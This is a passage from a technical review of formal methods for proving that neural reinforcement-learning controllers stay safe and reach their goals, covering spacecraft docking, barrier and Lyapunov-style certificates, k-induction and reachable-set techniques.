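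D₁ < D₀ implies that Dₖ < D₀ − ε for some k

As written, this would still not be enough, because the elliptical loop also satisfies it with ε = 0.02. Whenever the deputy is moving inwards on the loop, it soon gets more than 0.02 m closer, but it later moves out again and loses the gain.

To repair the argument, the property could also require that the deputy is still moving towards the chief at step k, unless it has docked by then. Each gain would then lead to another, and since D cannot fall below zero, the deputy would have to dock. The loop violates this requirement at its closest points, where the deputy stops moving inward and starts moving outward.

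Another solution is a single measure that combines position and velocity and falls at every step. The same group used a learned certificate of this kind, which does prove docking for other controllers trained on this task.

### Can the deputy leave the verified region?

The argument above applies the property repeatedly along one flight, so the deputy must be inside the verified region each time. The researchers do not show that it stays there, and from some states it cannot. For example, if the deputy is at x = 25 m and moving outward at 0.2 m/s, it is at about 25.16 m one second later, even with full opposing thrust.

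The deputy can also leave the region that the queries cover by going too fast, even if it obeys the speed limit. The limit allows about 0.25 m/s at a distance of 25 m, but the queries cover only speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis.

As with the vehicle earlier, an inductive invariant solves this problem by proving that every flight starting from a smaller set of states stays inside the verified region. Without it, even the modest conclusion that the deputy eventually moves towards the chief holds only for flights that stay inside that region.

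The 71 results do not cover the speed limit either. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, by largely the same researchers, suggests that this gap matters. They simulated 4,000 flights for each of several network sizes. A network with two layers of 16 neurons docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 30 percent of flights. That share was 5 percent with two layers of 32 and 100 percent with two layers of 64.

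The same paper sets out an ordinary induction query for the limit. To avoid the square roots, the researchers replace each length with the largest of 400 linear functions, one for each of 400 evenly spaced directions. The approximation is accurate to about 0.003 percent. They give no result for the query.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, an overview of the US Air Force research programme behind the work, that the collaboration proved both eventual docking and safety. This is true of the certificates but not of the k-induction result.

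### Polar coordinates

Before settling on the Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues tried describing the position by its distance r from the chief and an angle θ. The property then becomes much simpler, because r is the true distance and no absolute values are needed:

r′ − r < −ε or ṙ′ − ṙ < −ε

They trained a controller with polar inputs after adjusting the learning rate and the order and scaling of the inputs. The main obstacle was the equations of motion. They found no ready-made polar solution, so they converted the existing formulas. This introduced sines, cosines, square roots and an inverse tangent, so the next state was no longer a linear function of the current one. They tried to enclose the new formulas between linear bounds with the tool OVERT, but the result was too complex to verify.

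The change of coordinates had simplified the property but complicated the dynamics. With the Manhattan distance, both can be written in piecewise-linear form.

### Three failed attempts with reachable sets

The researchers also tried to prove docking by tracking sets of states instead of looking for a decreasing measure.

The forward version starts with a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the deputy can be in k steps later, plus some extra states that make the set simpler. This is repeated until a set lies entirely inside the goal square. The researchers could not find such a sequence. Each set has to include everything reachable from the one before, including from its extra states, so the sets tend to spread, while the goal square is only 0.7 m wide.

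The backward version starts from the goal and looks for a set of states certain to be in the goal k steps later, then for a set that leads into that one, and so on. Here it was hard to find a large enough set at each step. At 0.2 m/s, one step can extend the set by at most 0.2 m along an axis, so covering 25 m would take more than 120 steps even if every set were as large as possible.

In the third attempt, the researchers divided positions up to 10 m and velocities up to 1.6 m/s into a grid of cells. Marabou checked which neighbouring cells the deputy could enter from each cell in one step. If the resulting graph had no cycles and no path out of the grid, every flight would have to end at the goal. But the graph had cycles, which grew longer as they made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

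These paths need not correspond to real flights. An arrow from cell A to cell B means that *some* state in A leads to B, and an arrow from B to C may start from a different state in B. In one example, the path starts about 5 m from the chief on both axes and moves inwards for three cells. It then switches to a neighbouring cell with an outward velocity and drifts past the edge of the grid. According to *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, the problem occurs mainly at speeds near zero, where the deputy's next move is hard to predict, especially close to the goal.

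The induction query avoids this problem because it links k exact copies of the system, so every counterexample is a flight that the model can produce.

### Later work on the benchmark

In 2026, research on this task returned to reachable sets instead of completing the induction argument. A version of the benchmark is part of ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools. This version keeps the larger hyperbolic-tangent controller and requires only that the deputy obey the speed limit for 40 steps. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested six tools on it, including their new tool, CLIPPER. Four were inconclusive and two did not support the problem, although CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems in the full set. Barrett also worked on the 2024 docking study.

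In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) succeeded with a different kind of controller, which divides the state space into a very large number of cells and applies one fixed thrust in each. The verifier therefore never has to approximate a neural network's output over a range of inputs. It follows sets of states forward from the start, and if a set touches a forbidden state, a repair procedure changes the thrust in a few cells and tries again.

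They trained three such controllers and verified them all for starting positions between 70 and 120 m on both axes. It took more than 850 steps for every set to arrive in the goal square that Mandal and colleagues defined, and the deputy obeyed the speed limit throughout, including between steps. Because each flight ends at the dock, the verification covers the whole flight and proves both docking and safety from those positions. The three runs took between 15 and 65 minutes.

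Kresse and colleagues also changed their controllers to suit the proof, but far less than Mandal and colleagues did. One controller needed no repair, and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third, which broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated flights from the starting region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total.

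## Other proofs for unlimited time: learned certificates, k-step certificates and reachable sets

Mandal and colleagues' induction property allowed either distance or speed to fall, so a spacecraft can satisfy it forever by reducing each in turn while the other rises. Requiring a single number to fall at every step would rule this out. A function that assigns such a number to each state is one kind of certificate. Certificates are functions on states that satisfy certain inequalities, and checking those inequalities proves safety, liveness or both for all time. The hard part is finding the function. The solver then checks it one transition at a time, so the query usually needs only one copy of the policy, however long the run.

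### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate B proves safety. Oumer, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Discrete-Time Systems via Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates*, describe it as a function whose zero level set separates the unsafe states from every run that starts in an initial state. Three conditions are enough:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state x;
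- if B(x) ≤ 0 and the system can move from x to x′, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, so a barrier certificate is an invariant written as one inequality.

For the vehicle from the earlier sections, with p′ = p + v and v′ = ReLU(2 − p/4), B = p + 2v − 8 is a certificate for the limit p ≤ 8. Because speeds are never negative, B ≤ 0 is equivalent to the strengthening 0 ≤ v ≤ (8 − p)/2. Each step halves B inside this invariant.

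Many studies replace the third condition with a stricter one, B(x′) ≤ B(x) for every state, because it contains no "if" and suits optimisation software better. The vehicle's function fails this stricter condition because its values along the real run (−8, −4, −2, −1 and so on) rise at every step, although they never reach zero.

Every safe system has a certificate of the first kind, because its reachable states form an inductive invariant. Prajna and Rantzer derive a similar converse for nonlinear systems in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*. In practice, people search only among functions of a fixed form, such as low-degree polynomials or small neural networks, so the search can fail even when the system is safe.

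### Decreasing measures

Lyapunov functions come from the study of stability, where they act like energy that decreases until the system comes to rest. For liveness in discrete time, they work like the ranking functions mentioned for the docking task. The function V has a lower bound and decreases by at least some ε > 0 at every step until the system reaches its goal.

Suppose the vehicle's goal is to come within 0.4 of position 8. Its progress can be measured by V = 8 − p − v, the distance remaining after the next step. The current distance 8 − p does not work as a measure, because the vehicle starts at rest and gets no closer in the first step. V is never negative inside the invariant, and it falls by (8 − p)/4 at each step, which is more than 0.1 until the vehicle reaches the goal. Since V starts at 8, this proves that the vehicle arrives within 80 steps, though it actually takes eight.

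A successful liveness proof by k-induction also implicitly defines a decreasing measure. Let V(x) be the length of the longest run of non-good states that starts at x. If the liveness query is UNSAT at k, V is at most k − 1, and every step from a non-good state lowers it by at least one. k-induction works well when the maximum of V is small. When a run needs more than a hundred steps, as in docking, an explicit decreasing function can avoid the need for more than a hundred copies of the network.

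### Reach-while-avoid certificates

A reach-while-avoid certificate combines the two ideas in one function. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, the other 2024 study of the docking task, defines it with two thresholds α > β and a minimum decrease ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x;
- if x is not a goal state and V(x) ≤ β, then V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε, where x′ is the next state;
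- V(x) ≥ α for every bad state x.

V must also have a lower bound, m. Along a run, V starts at or below β and decreases by at least ε at each step until the run reaches the goal. V never rises to α, so the run avoids bad states on the way, and it reaches the goal in at most about (β − m)/ε steps. No condition applies to transitions out of the goal, so the guarantee holds only until the run gets there.

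For the vehicle, V can be 8 − p − v wherever 0 ≤ v ≤ (8 − p)/2, and 9 everywhere else. With β = 8, α = 9 and ε = 0.1, all three conditions hold, which proves that the vehicle gets within 0.4 of position 8 without passing 8 first.

### Training the certificate and the controller together

For the spacecraft, nobody could write such a function by hand, so the researchers trained a second neural network to serve as V. They didn't use unrolling because the controllers they simulated took about 50 steps or more to dock, which was too many to unroll. They also decided against induction because the spacecraft often flew in spirals, and they considered it difficult to find an inductive property that fits such irregular paths.

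The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a first controller with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the certificate and the controller together on sampled states, with a penalty for every violated inequality, until the total penalty is zero.
3. Ask Marabou whether any state in the whole region violates an inequality.
4. If it finds one, add several points near that state to the training data and return to step 2.

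The loop ends when Marabou finds no counterexample or after 12 hours. A penalty of zero covers only the sampled states, so the proof comes from step 3. Like the methods for strengthening a property, the loop uses counterexamples, but each one can change the policy as well as the invariant.

The controller had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the certificate had two of 30. The query for checking the decrease contains one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for each end of the transition. It has 160 ReLUs in total, a third as many as the largest k-induction query for docking.

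The researchers also simplified the learning task with a technique they call filtering. They fixed the values of goal states at −10 and unsafe states at 1.2, with β = 1 and α = 1.00001, rather than having the network learn suitable values. The third condition then holds automatically. The second becomes easier to learn because, without the fixed values, an untrained network might give some goal states a high value, and a transition into one of them would violate the condition.

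### What the docking certificates proved

The researchers first tried starting squares that extended 1 to 5 m from the chief in each direction, with five attempts per square. Without filtering, only one attempt in the whole experiment succeeded, on the smallest square. With filtering, all five attempts succeeded at 2 m, taking 1.9 hours on average. Two of the five succeeded at 3 m, and none at 4 or 5 m.

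To cover a larger starting region, they chained several controllers. The first learns to dock from a small square. The second starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state where the first controller's certificate is at most β, at which point the first controller takes over. Further stages extend the region in the same way. Each stage has its own certificate, and a simple rule determines which controller is used.

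Five stages were enough for a starting square extending 11 m in each direction. The reported time of 5.7 hours is the sum of the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so making only one attempt per stage would probably take longer. Every attempt at the second and later stages succeeded.

These certificates prove that the deputy docks and that it obeys the distance-dependent speed limit at every step until it docks. They also prove that it stays within 12 m of the chief on each axis, because states outside that square count as unsafe. The k-induction study lacked such a result, although its queries covered positions up to 25 m.

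The guaranteed upper bound on docking time is very loose. The researchers set ε to one ten-millionth, so if V ranges from −10 to 1, the certificate allows docking to take up to 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. Simulated flights with controllers of similar size took about a minute.

Such a small ε is also a numerical concern because linear programming software commonly tolerates errors of about one millionth, ten times the decrease that Marabou had to confirm. Training aimed for a much larger decrease of 0.0001 at the sampled states, which makes a hidden violation less likely but does not rule one out between samples. A larger ε in the final check would remove most of this doubt and shorten the guaranteed docking time.

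### Certificates that may rise for k steps

A function that must never rise can be hard to find. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, relaxed this requirement by borrowing from k-induction. Anand (2023), in *Formal Analysis of Control Systems via Inductive Approaches*, sets out two versions for deterministic systems. Write fᵏ(x) for the state k steps after x. The first version requires numbers ε ≥ 0 and d > kε such that:

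- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) ≥ d for every bad state;
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε for every state;
- B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state.

The function may therefore rise by up to ε in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than where it began. This implies safety because, in a run from an initial state, the last condition keeps B at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. Any other step comes at most k − 1 steps after one of these, so B is at most (k − 1)ε there. This is below d, so the state is not bad. The argument works for any d above (k − 1)ε, and some later papers use that threshold.

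Anand illustrates the gain with a system of eight numbered states. The system starts in state 1, and state 2.75 is bad but unreachable. If B has the form ax + b, then a must be positive, because B has to be higher at 2.75 than at 1. But the system can move from 1.5 to 2, which raises B, so no function of this form satisfies the ordinary non-increasing condition. With k = 3 and ε = 0.5, B = x − 1 works. From state 1, the system moves through 1.5, 2 and 0, and B goes from 0 to 0.5, 1 and −1.

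The second version drops ε and applies the ordinary k-induction rule to the property B ≤ 0, with B > 0 in every bad state. The earlier proof that the vehicle never passes position 9 has this form, with B = p − 9 and k = 4. Anand shows that the second version can succeed where the first fails. The vehicle is an example because its position never decreases, so p − 9 violates the first version's last condition for every k.

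Both versions allow a simpler certificate but make the query larger when the system contains a learned policy. As with unrolling, the query needs k copies of the network, in this case to compute fᵏ(x).

Murali, Trivedi and Zamani give a similar certificate for liveness in *A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*. They require B to be at least δ lower after k steps whenever the system has not yet reached its target. Because B has a lower bound, the system must eventually reach the target. Mandal and colleagues checked a similar condition for the spacecraft, but with more than one measure. If their 71 queries had used a single measure, even with a different k in each region, they would have proved docking for every flight that stays in the verified region.

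Murali and colleagues look for these functions by sampling an unknown system, so their guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. They found that fixing a failed search by raising k often took less effort than collecting more samples.

Other variants change the setting or the form of the function. Bak's *t-Barrier Certificates* (2018) extends k-induction to continuous time. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses several functions together to bound the probability that a random system stays safe. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) extends the idea from single states to the relation "y is reachable from x". It gives an example where a linear closure certificate proves safety although no quadratic barrier certificate exists.

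### A neural version for partly unknown systems

In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to satisfy the first version's conditions, in a loop of training and checking like the one for docking. They relax the conditions slightly by requiring the k-step condition only where B ≤ 0 and the one-step condition only where B ≤ (k − 1)ε, since the safety argument uses no other states.

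The systems are "unknown" in a limited sense. The user supplies a list of terms, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁), that includes every term in the true equations. The method then works out the coefficients from a single noise-free run. With six terms, seven measurements were enough.

They tested the method on three systems, each with two state variables:

| System | k | Hidden neurons in the certificate | Rounds of training |
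|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Equations with exponential and sine terms | 2 | 4 | 2 |

None of the systems contains a learned policy. The researchers also checked each finished certificate against the ordinary conditions, with k = 1, and found a counterexample every time. Those particular functions therefore needed the extra freedom, but the systems may still have ordinary certificates, since the training did not aim to find one. Wooding and colleagues report that the k-step version generally needed fewer rounds of training.

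The proof for the third example also has a gap, because the solver checked the conditions only for states between −2 and 2 on both axes, and the system can leave that square. Under the printed equations, a run from the corner (0.5, −2) of the initial region passes x₁ = 2 after about 30 steps. A complete proof would also have to show that runs which leave the square never later enter the unsafe region. The definition avoids this problem by assuming that the system never leaves its state space, which is false here.

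### Monotone systems with thousands of variables

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certify far larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic is a typical example, because more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. They also assume that raising a variable in an unsafe state never makes that state safe. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone k-inductive barrier certificate.

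This reduces a check over infinitely many states to a check of the corners of boxes that divide the state space. Every state in a box lies between the box's lowest and highest corners, and monotonicity keeps the later states in the same order. It is therefore enough to check, for each box, that if B stays below the threshold for k states from the lowest corner, it is also below the threshold k steps after the highest corner.

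A large k takes little computation here, because the program only simulates individual points forward and no solver has to reason about k linked copies of the system. In a traffic model with two road segments, k = 100 gave a certificate with four boxes in 0.05 seconds, while k = 1 needed 103,000 boxes.

| System | Variables | k | Time | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 9 minutes | No |
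| Coupled oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 1 minute | No |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3.9 hours | No |

Two earlier methods failed on all of these systems, either running out of memory or not finishing within 12 hours.

Some of these problems are easier than their dimensions suggest. In the traffic model, every density starts at 5 or less and must stay at 40 or less, and at most 7.5 cars enter per unit of time. If every segment has density 10, the model's formula gives an outflow of about 7.55 from each, so no density rises. Because the model is monotone, densities that are all at most 10 therefore stay that way forever. This makes "the highest density minus 10" an ordinary barrier certificate with k = 1, which a person with the equations can check in a few lines. Alavi and colleagues'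 program had access only to a simulator, so it could not check the certificate this way.

The oscillator networks are the only examples with a learned controller. The researchers trained it together with the certificate, without reinforcement learning, and forced it to be monotone. The task hardly needs a controller, because the coupling pulls the oscillators towards each other and the highest phase cannot rise even if every control input is zero.

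Monotonicity is a severe restriction for most control policies, because they act to reduce a variable when it gets too high. The vehicle's policy, for example, chooses a lower speed at a higher position, so the vehicle is not monotone. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but they do not test this on a reinforcement learning policy.

### Reachable sets that stop growing

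Another way to find an invariant is to compute forwards, starting with the set of initial states and repeatedly adding every state that the system can reach in one step. If a round adds nothing new, no transition leaves the set, so the set is an inductive invariant. If it also contains no bad state, the system is safe for all time.

Exact reachable sets quickly become too complicated, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. One such shape is a template polyhedron, whose flat sides face in directions fixed in advance. For each direction, the tool finds how far the next states can extend and places the side there. Rectangles and octagons are special cases.

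Whether the method works can depend on the choice of directions. Suppose the template for the vehicle has sides only for position and speed. After one step, the rectangle includes speeds up to 2. It also includes the highest position combined with the highest speed, which never occurs, so its upper limit on position grows by 2 at every further step and soon passes 8.

Adding a side for p + 2v solves this, since p + 2v ≤ 8 is the invariant. But the computed limit on p + 2v then rises through 0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on without reaching 8, so the set never stops growing. The tool has to try the limit 8 directly and confirm that no transition leaves the enlarged set.

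Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker applied this approach to reinforcement learning in 2021. They enclosed the reachable states in template polyhedra and computed each polyhedron by solving an optimisation problem. Their method does not change the policy, and the user has to guess only the template's directions, not an invariant. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits them with the first technique for verifying that a neural policy keeps a system in a safe region for unlimited time.

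Bacci and Parker then extended template polyhedra to settings with randomness in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They compared different shapes and found that general templates had benefits over rectangles and octagons, which fits the vehicle example. Kresse and colleagues' docking proof also follows sets of states forward, but every flight ends at the dock, so the proof doesn't need the sets to stop growing.

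### How the methods compare

All of these methods need a model of the environment or a simulator, and any errors in it carry over to their results. The methods differ in what else the user provides and in what the user has left after a failed attempt.

| Method | What else the user supplies | Policy | Result of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-induction | A property, and often a strengthening | Can stay fixed | A run that may start in an unreachable state, or a timeout |
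| Reach-while-avoid certificate | Goal and bad states, and the size of the certificate network | Retrained in the docking study | States where the latest candidate breaks a condition |
| k-step barrier certificate | The form of B, and values for k and ε | No policy from reinforcement learning in the examples above | States where the latest candidate breaks a condition |
| Reachable set | The directions of the template | Stays fixed | A set that keeps growing or touches a bad state |

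None of these failures proves that the policy is unsafe. A k-induction failure is probably the easiest to investigate, because it is a concrete run that someone can replay in a simulator. A state where a learned certificate fails to decrease may reveal a flaw in the policy, or it may mean only that the certificate needs more training. The user has to find out which if the policy is fixed, but not if the program can change both networks. An enclosing set that touches a bad state is even harder to interpret, because the set includes states that no run visits.

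Retraining makes a proof easier to obtain, but the proof then applies to a new policy. That is acceptable during development but doesn't help someone assessing a controller already in use, such as Aurora. Barrier certificates can't help with Aurora as modelled either, for the same reason that no strengthening can. A decreasing measure could still prove Aurora's liveness properties, but it would have to decrease for every response the network model allows.

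None of the studies described here applies two of these methods to the same trained policy. The two docking studies come closest, since they share a task, a solver and a controller size. But their networks differ because the certificate loop changes its controllers during training, and their regions and properties differ too. A fairer test would freeze the controller that passed all 71 induction queries and train only a certificate for it. If that succeeded, it would supply the missing proof that this controller docks, and the two sets of solving times could then be compared.
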